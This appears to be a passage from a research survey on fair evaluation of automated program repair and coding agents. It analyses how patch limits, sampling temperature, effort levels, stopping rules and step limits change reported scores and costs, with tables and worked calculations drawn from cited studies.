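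Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 118 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found beam sizes from 50 to 1,000. Some papers justified their choice by citing earlier evaluations. Renzullo and colleagues argue that even equal beam sizes wouldn't make two searches equal, because the models also differ in vocabulary and patch length. For instance, SeqTrans has a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, while CURE has 50,000.

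A uniform limit can also favour one kind of tool. StandUp4NPR, a shared test platform for learned repair tools, can limit them all to the same resources. But Renzullo and colleagues point out that it requires a tool to generate all its patches before any testing. This works for beam search, but it rules out every repair loop that uses a failed patch to write the next one.

### Counting patches until one passes

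*On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures the number of patch candidates (NPC) a tool needs to reach one that passes, an idea it credits to earlier work by Qi and colleagues. NPC includes candidates that don't compile, those that fail a test, and the first plausible patch.

Liu and colleagues ran 16 Java tools, all older than today's language models, on 395 Defects4J bugs. They gave every tool the same information about where the bug might be and let it try up to 10,000 patches per bug. They preferred a patch limit to a time limit because running time depends on the machine and the project. Earlier studies had also set very different time limits, such as 30 minutes for ACS and five hours for SimFix.

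The published figures allow an estimate of the ranking under a much lower limit. The table covers the four tools with the most correct fixes. Its last column is calculated from the published medians and averages.

| Tool | Correct fixes, limit of 10,000 | Median NPC for those fixes | Correct fixes, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFix | 25 | 447 | at most 12 |
| TBar | 24 | 120 | at most 12 |
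| AVATAR | 19 | 136 | at most 9 |
| ACS | 17 | 2 | at least 15 |

The limit on candidates can decide which program repair tool wins. With a limit of 100, ACS would move from fourth place to first. It needed 17 candidates on average for its 17 correct fixes, or about 290 in total, so at most two fixes can have taken more than 100, and it would keep at least 15. SimFix needed at least 447 candidates for each of 13 of its 25 correct fixes, so it would keep at most 12. None of the other 12 tools could overtake ACS, as none had more than 12 correct fixes even at the full limit.

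A lower limit can also leave fewer wrong patches for a developer to reject. FixMiner, another of the 16 tools, produced plausible patches for 33 bugs and correct ones for 12 of them. Liu and colleagues calculated that if it had stopped working on a bug after 100 patches that compiled but failed a test, it would have lost one correct fix and avoided nine wrong ones.

NPC has a serious weakness as a measure of efficiency. It covers only the bugs for which a tool found a plausible patch, so the tool can try thousands of patches on every other bug without raising its average. NPC also counts a wrong patch as a success if it passes the tests. Nopol usually needed only one candidate, the best possible score, but just 1 of its 31 plausible patches was correct. Researchers should therefore report NPC together with the number of correct fixes and the number of candidates tried on bugs that the tool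 never fixed.

### What reviews of LLM-based repair report now

Recent reviews list each system's patch limit beside its score. For Defects4J, Yang and colleagues list 32 patches per bug for TSAPR, 500 for ChatRepair, 1,000 for KNOD and 5,000 for Repilot, and they decline to rank the results. These limits aren't always certain, since the 2023 ChatRepair paper gives 100 and 200 rather than 500.

The share of surveyed systems reporting pass@1 rose from 1 of 12 in 2023 to 5 of 16 in 2024 and 13 of 30 in 2025. Results with this label can still involve different amounts of work. Yang and colleagues therefore ask papers on repair loops to state the loop's limit and stopping criteria, and Kiecker and colleagues also want authors to justify the limit.

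As in comparisons with repeated sampling, a lead is still informative if the winner had the smaller limit. Apart from chance, the winner should still lead if both tools are given the same limit, anywhere between the original two, provided that neither tool works differently when its limit changes.

Applying this rule requires knowing how many patches each tool could try. TSAPR, which searches a tree of possible patches, fixed 201 of 835 Defects4J bugs with up to 32 patches per bug. RepairAgent, also using GPT-3.5, fixed 164. If RepairAgent was limited to one patch per bug, as the survey's "pass@1" label suggests, it might have overtaken TSAPR with more. If it was allowed 160, as Wu and colleagues count, TSAPR would lead at every shared limit from 32 to 160, provided both tools had the same information about where the bugs were.

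## Whether temperature should be the same for every model

The best temperature for a whole benchmark can depend on the number of attempts, as it did for the single token in the choice between `<` and `<=` in a loop condition. Suppose a benchmark has only two bugs. At a low temperature, a model writes almost the same patch for a given bug on every attempt, and it always fixes the first bug and never the second. At a higher temperature, each attempt fixes the first bug with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. With one attempt per bug, the low temperature is better, with an expected score of 50% compared with 45%. With ten attempts, the low temperature still scores 50%, while the higher temperature scores about 95%.

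A higher temperature usually makes a single attempt less likely to succeed, but it also makes attempts differ more, which helps only if there are several. Two systems with different budgets may therefore perform best at different temperatures, and requiring them to use the same one can put either at a disadvantage.

Chen and colleagues (2021) found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter version of Codex was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For the variant tuned further on standalone functions, they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. They suggest that the extra tuning narrowed the range of programs the model wrote, so it needed a higher temperature to vary them.

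Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature separately for each $k$. This requires more sampling, because one pool of attempts is enough to estimate pass@k for every $k$, but only at the temperature used to generate it. On APPS, they used 0.6 for everything from pass@1 to pass@1000, and noted that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1.

### How training changes the best temperature

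The best temperature also depends on how a model was trained. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on maths problems: the pretrained model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one tuned on maths. Each version answered every question many times, and the scaffold combined the answers. For each version, Du and colleagues found the temperature range that kept accuracy within two percentage points of its peak. The middle of this range was lowest for the pretrained model, higher for the instruction-tuned one and highest for the maths-tuned one. It also rose with the number of answers per question, but changed little beyond 32.

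They then tested more models and measured the entropy of each one's next-token probabilities as it answered. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours one. Models with higher entropy tended to do best at lower temperatures, with a correlation between entropy and best temperature of −0.90 on maths problems and −0.78 on short Python problems. This makes sense because extra randomness does more harm when a model's probability is already spread widely.

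Du and colleagues therefore call the common practice of using one temperature for every model "clearly suboptimal". They suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for models tuned to the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones. The range for general models is a less reliable guide for newer models, some of which did best at temperatures well above it in later tests on code.

### How success on one question varies with temperature

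Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, provide the most detailed measurements. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, maths problems from MATH-500, and multiple-choice questions from Hi-ToM about what characters think other characters believe. For most questions they drew about 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

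As temperature increased, a model's success rate on a single question nearly always either fell from 100% or rose from zero to a single peak and then fell. It starts at 100% or zero because at temperature 0 the model gives the same answer every time, and that answer is either right or wrong. At very high temperatures the output becomes close to random, so almost every answer fails.

The lowest temperature works best for questions of the first kind, while questions of the second kind can be solved only with some randomness. The best temperature for a whole benchmark depends on the proportion of each kind and on how many attempts the model gets.

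To compare questions, Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-P)}$$

where $P$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. $H$ is the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success, so a question that the model solves one time in ten has a hardness of about 9.5. On LiveCodeBench, harder questions tended to have higher best temperatures, once the researchers set aside those with a peak close to 0. Harder questions also had a narrower range of temperatures that worked well, but the range shrank slowly.

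### Why one temperature is nearly as good as a mixture

If different questions have different best temperatures, a system might do better by spreading its attempts over several. Suppose that two questions peak at different temperatures. At its own best temperature each succeeds with probability $P_E$, and at the other's it almost never does. At a compromise temperature between the two, both succeed with probability $P_C$. With $K$ attempts per question, a system can use the compromise throughout or divide its attempts equally between the two peaks. The chances of solving a question are then

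$$1-(1-P_C)^K \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-P_E)^{K/2}$$

Dividing the attempts wastes half of them on each question. When the probabilities are small, dividing is worthwhile only if $P_E$ is more than about twice $P_C$. For example, if $P_E$ is 0.2 and $K$ is 10, dividing the attempts solves each question with probability 0.67. The compromise solves each with probability 0.80 if $P_C$ is 0.15, and 0.57 if $P_C$ is 0.08. In the data, most questions of similar hardness shared a temperature at which each had at least half its best success rate, so a compromise was usually available.

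Questions of very different hardness overlap less, but few of them matter at any one budget. The chance of solving a question within $K$ attempts is $1-e^{-K/H}$, so one more attempt adds roughly

$$\frac{1}{H}\,e^{-K/H}$$

For a given $K$, the gain from one more attempt is largest when $H = K$. After ten attempts, one more adds about 3.7 percentage points on a question of hardness 10 and 0.9 points on one of hardness 100. It adds almost nothing on a question of hardness 1, because the model has nearly always solved it already. Raising the success rate by a tenth has about the same effect as making a tenth more attempts, so the best temperature depends largely on the same questions. A temperature chosen for the budget therefore suits most of the questions whose outcome is still uncertain.

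Orly and colleagues also calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for each number of attempts. On LiveCodeBench, with up to 512 attempts, this mixture beat the best single temperature for that number by at most half a percentage point. Using the same temperature for every number of attempts did worse. For Mistral, each fixed temperature fell about 10% behind the best mixture at some number of attempts.

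These small open models answered in one step, without error messages or tools. A repair loop may respond differently to temperature because its later prompts already differ from the first. For repeated sampling, the result still makes a fair comparison simpler, because evaluators can tune one temperature per model and budget instead of a whole schedule.

### One temperature for all

Evaluators can give every model the same temperature, use the value that each model's maker recommends, or find the best value for each model and each $k$. We can use the tables that Orly and colleagues publish to estimate how much using the same temperature for every model would lower success rates. The figures below are success rates on LiveCodeBench, with each model's best temperature in brackets.

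| Model | 1 attempt, T = 0.2 | 1 attempt, T = 0.8 | 1 attempt, best T | 16 attempts, T = 0.2 | 16 attempts, T = 0.8 | 16 attempts, best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.1% | 40.7% | 40.8% (0.9) | 70.4% | 79.6% | 79.6% (0.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 16.4% | 18.6% (0.3) | 33.4% | 47.5% | 47.5% (0.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 57.5% | 58.5% (0.1) | 71.6% | 79.0% | 79.9% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.2% | 4.8% | 5.1% (0.7) | 19.0% | 35.0% | 36.2% (0.7) |

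Each row excludes questions the model almost never solved at any temperature, so the rows show how temperature affects each model but don't rank the models.

A shared temperature of 0.8 lowers scores here by at most about two points. A shared 0.2 is much worse with 16 attempts, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by 8 points and Qwen3-0.6B's by 17. Such uneven losses can distort a ranking. A low temperature isn't always best for a single attempt, either. GPT-OSS 20B did best at 0.9 in the table, and DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0.

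A temperature that works for code can be wrong for other tasks. With a single attempt, GPT-OSS 20B did best at 0.2 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-8B did best at 2.5 on Hi-ToM. Guessing probably explains part of the Hi-ToM result, because each question has 15 options and the evaluation included only questions that a model usually got wrong.

*Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for program repair. The model describes a faulty Java function in English, then writes a new function from that description, in the hope that the new function won't contain the bug. It does this several times per bug. The table shows how many of 423 bugs from four benchmarks received at least one plausible patch.

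| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77 | 101 | 112 | 122 | 123 | 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94 | 121 | 125 | 138 | 129 | 136 |

GPT-3.5 did best at a temperature of 1.0 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.6. This difference in best temperature is uncertain, because each figure comes from one run and GPT-4o-mini fixed only two fewer bugs at 1.0 than at 0.6. The benefit of raising the temperature above 0 is much clearer.

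GPT-4o-mini beats GPT-3.5 at every shared temperature, but its lead is 20 bugs at 0.2 and only 6 at 1.0. When each model runs at its own best temperature, the lead is 8 bugs. Comparing them at mismatched temperatures could reverse the order, since GPT-3.5 at 1.0 beats GPT-4o-mini at 0.4 or below.

Using the same temperature for every model is acceptable if it suits the number of attempts. A very low temperature is a poor choice when each model makes many attempts, especially for the repeated-sampling baseline, whose attempts are almost identical at temperature 0.

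### The maker's recommended value

Using the temperature that a model's maker recommends avoids tuning on the test set and is probably close to what most users do. But the maker may have assumed a different number of attempts than the comparison uses. The developers of the code models SantaCoder, InCoder and StarCoder used 0.2 for a single output and 0.8 for up to 100. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues needed several patches per bug and found that 0.2 gave too little variety, so they chose 0.3 for the description and 0.4 for the code.

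The temperatures for the GPT models, 0.3 for the description and 0.2 for the code, were based on general advice to use low temperatures for code. In the temperature test, 0.2 produced plausible patches for 29 fewer bugs than the best setting with GPT-3.5, and for 17 fewer with GPT-4o-mini. The advice didn't suit a tool that can test several answers, though it may have been sensible for a programmer who wants only one.

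The study also chose temperatures in two different ways for its main results. It ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini at the temperatures that did best on the same four benchmarks, but kept the recommended values for GPT-4 because testing more would have cost too much. GPT-4 still came first, with plausible patches for 151 bugs. Extra tuning therefore can't explain its lead, which might have been larger if it had been tuned too.

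A model's recommended temperature is a reasonable default when each system makes one attempt. When systems make more than one, evaluators should check that the recommendation was meant for repeated sampling.

### The best value for each model and each k

Choosing the best temperature for each model and each $k$ removes the handicap, but the choice has to be made on separate tasks. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) compared models trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once with ordinary ones, using the temperature with the highest test score for each model, benchmark and $k$. They disclose this and call the results "oracle temperatures", since a user who doesn't know the answers couldn't choose them.

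Both kinds of model had the same advantage, so much of it probably cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when a reader compares one of these scores with a result from another paper. The 2021 comparison of Codex with other models was less even, because Chen and colleagues reported the best result from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and the best from two for GPT-J.

Orly and colleagues measured how much choosing the temperature on the same questions used for scoring can inflate a score. For each question, they picked the best temperature using all the other questions, scored it on the one left out, and averaged the results. On LiveCodeBench these scores were often identical to those from choosing on the full set, and the largest gap was 1.2 points. But they had over a thousand answers per question at each temperature, so chance had little effect on the scores. A repair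 paper that tries six temperatures with one run each chooses among much noisier scores, so the inflation is likely to be larger.

The separate tuning tasks don't have to match the test set closely in difficulty. Orly and colleagues randomly reweighted the questions, chose a temperature on the reweighted set and scored it on the original one. With moderate reweighting, about 99% of the choices lost less than a tenth of the score. The choice was less safe with few attempts. In the most heavily reweighted sets, about 30% of the choices for Mistral on LiveCodeBench lost more than a tenth when it had only four attempts. The tuning tasks should still be of the same kind as the test tasks, because the best temperature differed so much between code, maths and Hi-ToM.

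Tuning can also take little compute. According to the LiveCodeBench tables, trying only 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 would have brought all four models within a percentage point of their best result at 1, 16 and 512 attempts. A repair paper could run every system at these three temperatures on a few dozen bugs outside the test set, then test each system at its best temperature. This would give every system the same small tuning budget.

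Evaluators who have no spare tasks with known answers can choose a temperature with TURN, a method from Du and colleagues. It measures the model's entropy at a series of temperatures. Entropy rises slowly at first and then sharply, because one badly chosen token makes further mistakes more likely. TURN picks the temperature where the sharp rise begins and adds 0.1 if the system needs only one correct answer among many. It requires the probabilities of many candidate tokens at every step, so it is best suited to models that evaluators run themselves.

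### When the temperature changes along with the method

Two systems with the same backbone and number of calls can still differ in temperature. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on writing lint checks, small programs that flag a particular mistake in Android code. Its benchmark has 113 checks, each with a written description and hidden tests.

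In the first part of the study, each model wrote five independent versions of a check at temperature 0.8. In the second, it wrote one version at temperature 0.2 and had up to four chances to repair it, using compiler errors and messages from failed tests. The table shows the share of checks solved. The results for independent sampling use the best of three prompts, and those for repair use the plain version of the loop.

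| Model | Five independent samples, T = 0.8 | Repair loop, up to five calls, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 48.7% | 49.6% |

Fakorede and colleagues allowed both repair and repeated sampling at most five calls, but the temperature changed along with the method. They warn that the comparison therefore "does not isolate the effect of repair". In their summary, they are less careful and attribute most of the gain to the repair loop.

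The summary is probably right for three of the models. All four models that Orly and colleagues tested did better at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.2 when they had six independent attempts at a programming task. Independent sampling therefore probably had the better of the two temperatures, and the repair loop still scored 13 to 19 points higher for those three models. For Kimi, the loop solved only one more check than independent sampling, a difference far too small to attribute to either the method or the temperature.

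Two more runs would settle the question, one with five independent samples at 0.2 and one with a repair loop at 0.8. Olausson and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of self-repair by using 0.8 for both methods. The second part of the lint-check study also has cleaner comparisons, because the temperature stays at 0.2. For example, adding relevant entries from the Android Lint reference to the repair prompts raised Kimi's score from 49.6% to 63.7%, and temperature can't explain that gain.

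### Models with an effort level instead

Some commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, accept only their default temperature. Researchers who include such a model in a comparison can't tune its temperature to the number of attempts, and can use the same temperature for every model only if they choose that model's default. Leaving each model at its default is the only policy that works for every model, and mini-SWE-agent has done this since release 2.x.

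A model with a fixed temperature can be at a disadvantage in repeated sampling if its default produces attempts that are too similar. Evaluators could vary the prompt between attempts instead, but they would have to do the same for the other models. If they tune the temperature of an open model and can't tune a commercial one, they should also report the open model's results at its default temperature, so that readers can see how much of the gap comes from tuning.

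Many recent models have an effort setting, which mainly changes how long an attempt is, and therefore what it costs. It doesn't replace temperature, and a model can have both settings. Orly and colleagues, for example, kept GPT-OSS 20B at medium effort while they varied its temperature on two of their benchmarks.

Effort is thus closer to a budget than to a sampling temperature.

The best effort level, like the best temperature, can depend on the number of attempts. In the coding-agent results from Artificial Analysis, three attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort would cost about as much as one at high effort. Treating the index scores as success rates again, a single attempt succeeds 48% of the time at low effort and 58% at high effort. Three low-effort attempts would include a correct one 86% of the time if every task had the same 48% chance, but only 48% of the time if the model always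 solved the same tasks. The actual figure must lie between these two. Artificial Analysis already runs each task three times, so counting the tasks solved at least once at low effort would show whether three low-effort attempts are a better use of the money than one high-effort attempt.

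## How stopping rules change scores and costs

A run can end when a patch passes the available tests, when the system reaches a limit on steps, tokens or money, or when the model signals that it is finished. Many systems combine these rules, and two systems with the same limit can do very different amounts of work.

### Stopping at the first plausible patch

Suppose that each attempt at a bug passes the tests with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the system stops at the first pass or after $k$ attempts. The first attempt always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability $1-p$, and the third only if both fail, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. The expected number of attempts is therefore

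$$1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, the system makes 2.8 attempts on average. It still finds a plausible patch 83% of the time, the same as if it always made all five attempts, but it makes little more than half as many. The average falls to 1.6 attempts with $p = 0.6$ and rises to 4.1 with $p = 0.1$.

A repair tool uses fewer of its allowed attempts when its underlying model is stronger. *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeCorrector, a repair tool limited to 6,400 attempts in total, used 4,003 with DeepSeek-V3.2-chat and 6,305 with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

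The formula applies to one bug at a time, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it underestimates the average number of attempts. If a system with a limit of five attempts always fixes half the bugs and never fixes the rest, it makes one attempt on each of the first half and five on each of the others, or three on average. The formula with $p = 0.5$ gives 1.9. Most attempts can go to bugs that the system never fixes. Of CodeCorrector's 4,003 attempts with DeepSeek, 3,450 went to the 345 bugs it failed to repair.

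### CodeCorrector against ChatRepair

Liu and colleagues compared CodeCorrector with their own setup of ChatRepair on 640 faulty C++ programs from AtCoder, a competitive programming site. Both tools received the exact faulty lines and had up to ten rounds per bug at temperature 1. CodeCorrector stopped at the first plausible patch, while ChatRepair always used all ten rounds. The paper does not report the values in the last column of the table, which are reconstructed from its figures.

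| With DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | CodeCorrector | ChatRepair | ChatRepair, stopping at the first plausible patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 295 | 292 | 292 |
| Attempts | 4,003 | 6,400 | about 4,070 to 4,200 |
| Repairs per dollar | 47.62 | 71.43 | roughly 110 |

Liu and colleagues count a bug as repaired if a patch passes all the collected tests, so ChatRepair couldn't raise its score by continuing after it found a plausible patch. In the extra rounds, it produced 129 more plausible patches, all for bugs that already had one.

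The reconstruction uses the number of bugs that each tool repaired in each of the first five rounds, and in rounds six to ten together. ChatRepair would still have made ten attempts on each of the 348 bugs it never repaired, or 3,480 attempts. The 259 bugs it repaired in the first five rounds would have taken 394 attempts, and the 33 it repaired in later rounds would have taken six to ten each. The total would have been 4,072 to 4,204 attempts.

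For CodeCorrector, the same calculation gives a range of 3,981 to 4,049, which includes the reported 4,003. In a later experiment on 211 harder bugs, Liu and colleagues had ChatRepair stop at the first plausible patch to save money. With DeepSeek-V3.2-chat, ChatRepair made 1,550 attempts, which is also within the calculated range of 1,532 to 1,580.

The estimate of 110 repairs per dollar is less certain, because it assumes that every attempt costs the same. A request for an alternative to a successful patch may have a longer or shorter prompt than an ordinary repair request. Still, the different stopping rules probably made ChatRepair's cost advantage look much smaller than it was. ChatRepair repaired 1.5 times as many bugs per dollar as CodeCorrector in the published comparison, and would have repaired about 2.3 times as many if both had used the same rule.

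With GPT-4o-mini, the limit on rounds also determines which tool repairs more bugs. CodeCorrector leads ChatRepair by 121 repairs to 115 after five rounds but trails it by 126 to 140 after ten. ChatRepair's restart after every third round may help it late in a run. With all three backbones that Liu and colleagues tested on the full set of bugs, ChatRepair repaired more bugs in the fourth round than in the third. A limit of three rounds would have ended each run just before that restart.

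### What happens when the tests are weak

Stopping early saves work without lowering the score only if the tests reject every wrong patch. Let $p$ now be the probability that an attempt is correct, and $f$ the probability that a wrong patch passes the tests. If correct patches always pass, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If a wrong patch passes with probability $f = 0.05$, then 90% of accepted patches are correct for a system that writes a correct patch with probability $p = 0.3$, and 69% for one with $p = 0.1$. Wrong patches are equally likely to pass in both systems, but the weaker system writes more of them, so they make up a larger share of the patches it accepts.

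More attempts can't raise the share of plausible patches that are correct. With 20 attempts, the weaker system finds a plausible patch for 96% of such bugs but a correct one for only 66%. With unlimited attempts, it would find a correct patch for 69%, so a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would beat it however many attempts the weaker system gets.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling with models that are now old. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked those against HumanEval+'s much larger test set. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger test set more often. Several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026)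 finds the same link between a model's accuracy and how often its accepted programs are wrong on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests.

Wrong patches can also do harm. If a wrong patch does $c$ times as much harm as a correct patch does good, an accepted patch is worth having on average only if $p > c(1-p)f$. The system with $p = 0.1$ meets this condition only if $c$ is below 2.2, while the one with $p = 0.3$ still meets it when $c$ is 8.5.

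A system fixes the easy bugs first, so later attempts go mostly to hard bugs, where a patch that passes is more likely to be wrong. Extra attempts can therefore stop being worthwhile after a certain point, even if computation is ignored. If all bugs were equally hard, extra attempts would be worthwhile either always or never. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct HumanEval program a value of 1 and each wrong accepted program a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even with no penalty for computation, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, and for some weak models it was zero.

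If a repair tool continues after its first plausible patch, as the original ChatRepair does, someone has to choose among the plausible patches. In the example with $p = 0.1$ and 20 attempts, the first plausible patch is correct for 66% of the bugs, while at least one of the 20 patches is correct for 88%. A paper that counts a bug as fixed when any of the patches is correct would report the higher figure, but a user would reach it only by always picking a correct patch when there is one.

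### Stopping on the tests that decide the score

An evaluator can also reach 88% in this example by giving the stopping rule access to perfect scoring tests. The loop would then reject every wrong patch and continue, which it couldn't do for a real user who lacks those tests. Simhadri's Reflexion runs had the same kind of advantage. In the comparison of ChatRepair and CodeCorrector, the same tests identified plausible patches and determined the score, so both tools may have produced fewer correct repairs than were counted.

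Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, describe an experiment on 449 tasks from TDD-Bench Verified that kept the two sets of tests apart. A program generated tests from the issue, and the scaffold used them to judge patches. The benchmark's own tests remained hidden until the end. The table shows the results for two pre-2026 models before and after they revised their initial patches using the generated tests.

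| Model and stage | Passed the generated tests | Also passed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initial | 229 | 179 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised | 251 | 187 |
| GPT-4o, initial | 176 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, revised | 198 | 127 |

Revision added 22 plausible patches for each model, but only 8 or 9 that also passed the withheld tests. Using the generated tests both to decide when to stop and to score the results would therefore have made the gain look more than twice as large as it was.

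### When the model decides that it has finished

Coding agents usually run their own tests and stop when the model submits a patch. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents do after those tests first pass. They replayed the commands from recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, saved the patch after each command, and scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests.

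After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, mostly to run other tests, write new test scripts and clean up. In runs with a passing test, these commands accounted for 42% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent. In at least 80% of these mini-SWE-agent runs, the model then submitted the patch it already had.

The extra work has some use, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a more cautious rule of submitting a patch once it has passed the agent's tests twice without changing. The table compares this rule with letting the same runs finish.

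| Model and scaffold | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 22.8% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 54.2% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 13.5% | +0.9 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 2.4% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent | 0% | 0.0 points |

The savings for Qwen3.6-27B are clear, but the data don't rule out a loss of more than two points in mini-SWE-agent. To explain the differences, Yang and colleagues write the change in the share of tasks solved as

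$$\Delta Q = -r\,u\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that the rule ends early and $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The last factor, $\delta$, is the net benefit of such a change: the share of changes that turn a failing patch into a passing one, minus the share that do the reverse.

With Qwen3.6-27B, later changes are about equally useful in both scaffolds ($\delta$ is 0.07 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.08 in SWE-agent). But the agent makes them in 40% of stopped runs in SWE-agent and only 10% in mini-SWE-agent, so stopping early does more damage in SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\delta$ is −0.18, so later changes break more patches than they repair. For GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-Coder, $r$ is close to zero because these agents rarely see the repository's tests pass.

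Imposing this rule on every agent would therefore help some and hurt others. Letting each model decide when to stop can instead lead to unnecessary work. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In well over half of the cases where it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests.

Models also continue for too long on tasks they will fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed runs of five models and prompted each model at every step to estimate how much more budget it needed or declare the task impossible. In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

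A stopping rule from outside the model can sometimes do better. *EET* (2026) ends runs early using experience from other tasks. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the cost of mini-SWE-agent by 19%, while the share of tasks solved rose from 55.6% to 56.6%. The versions with and without EET use the same model and basic scaffold, so a leaderboard that compared them by cost would be comparing stopping rules.

### Runs that reach the limit

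The same step limit can affect models very differently. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) ran three models without a step limit on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the TRAE Agent scaffold. The table shows how many steps the models took.

| Model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44 | 52 | 63.75 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 28.5 | 44.5 | 63% |
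| GPT-4.1 | 38.75 | 49.5 | 66.25 | 62% |

A limit of 44 steps would have let Gemini finish nearly three-quarters of its tasks but Claude only about a quarter, unless the limit changed how they worked. Claude's 12-point lead could easily have disappeared under that limit. Step counts can differ even more between other models. In the SWE-bench runs by Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12 steps and Qwen3 235B averaged 63.

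A step limit can also distort a comparison between prompts. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 with more and less detailed descriptions of the same tasks. A limit of 60 steps cut off runs with less detailed descriptions more often, because those runs took more steps. All but four of the 112 affected runs finished when rerun with a limit of 120.

Evaluators have to decide how to score a run that reaches the limit. Yang and colleagues tested two options on their recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B, with the limit at the 75th percentile of run lengths. Counting every run that reached the limit as a failure lowered the score by 8 to 16 points. Submitting whatever patch the agent had by then lowered it by at most 4.3 points. Both options reduced cost by the same 13% to 21%. Two evaluators could therefore use the same model, scaffold and limit and still publish scores several points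 apart.

Studies differ in how they treat a run that exceeds its budget. Lin and colleagues count it as a failure, while *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) scores whatever file the agent left behind. In question answering, Simhadri's scaffold gives the default answer "not enough info" on FEVER, which is sometimes right. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, take an answer from the best line of search so far.

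Counting a run that reaches its limit before finishing as a failure makes sense if the user would receive nothing. If the product would hand over its current patch, scoring that patch better reflects what the user gets. Reporting how many runs reached the limit lets readers judge how much this choice could change the score. For example, if a system solved 60% of its tasks and another 10% counted as failures only because they reached the limit, scoring the patches from those runs would have given a total between 60% and 70%.

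Time limits can also make scores depend on the speed of the hardware as well as on the model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, ran 36 models in mini-SWE-agent with limits of 250 steps and two hours per task, and counted any run that exceeded two hours as unresolved. They ran up to 30 tasks in parallel, so a model might have solved more tasks on a less busy server. They excluded DeepSeek's models because pilot runs took too long.

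### Whether the agent knows its limit

Agents can plan around a limit if the scaffold shows it to them. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* added a count of the commands used so far to each message in mini-SWE-agent. Without the count, agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit competing programs, shows models the steps and money they have used, along with the limit on each. Some models still often ran out of steps, though almost none reached the spending limit.

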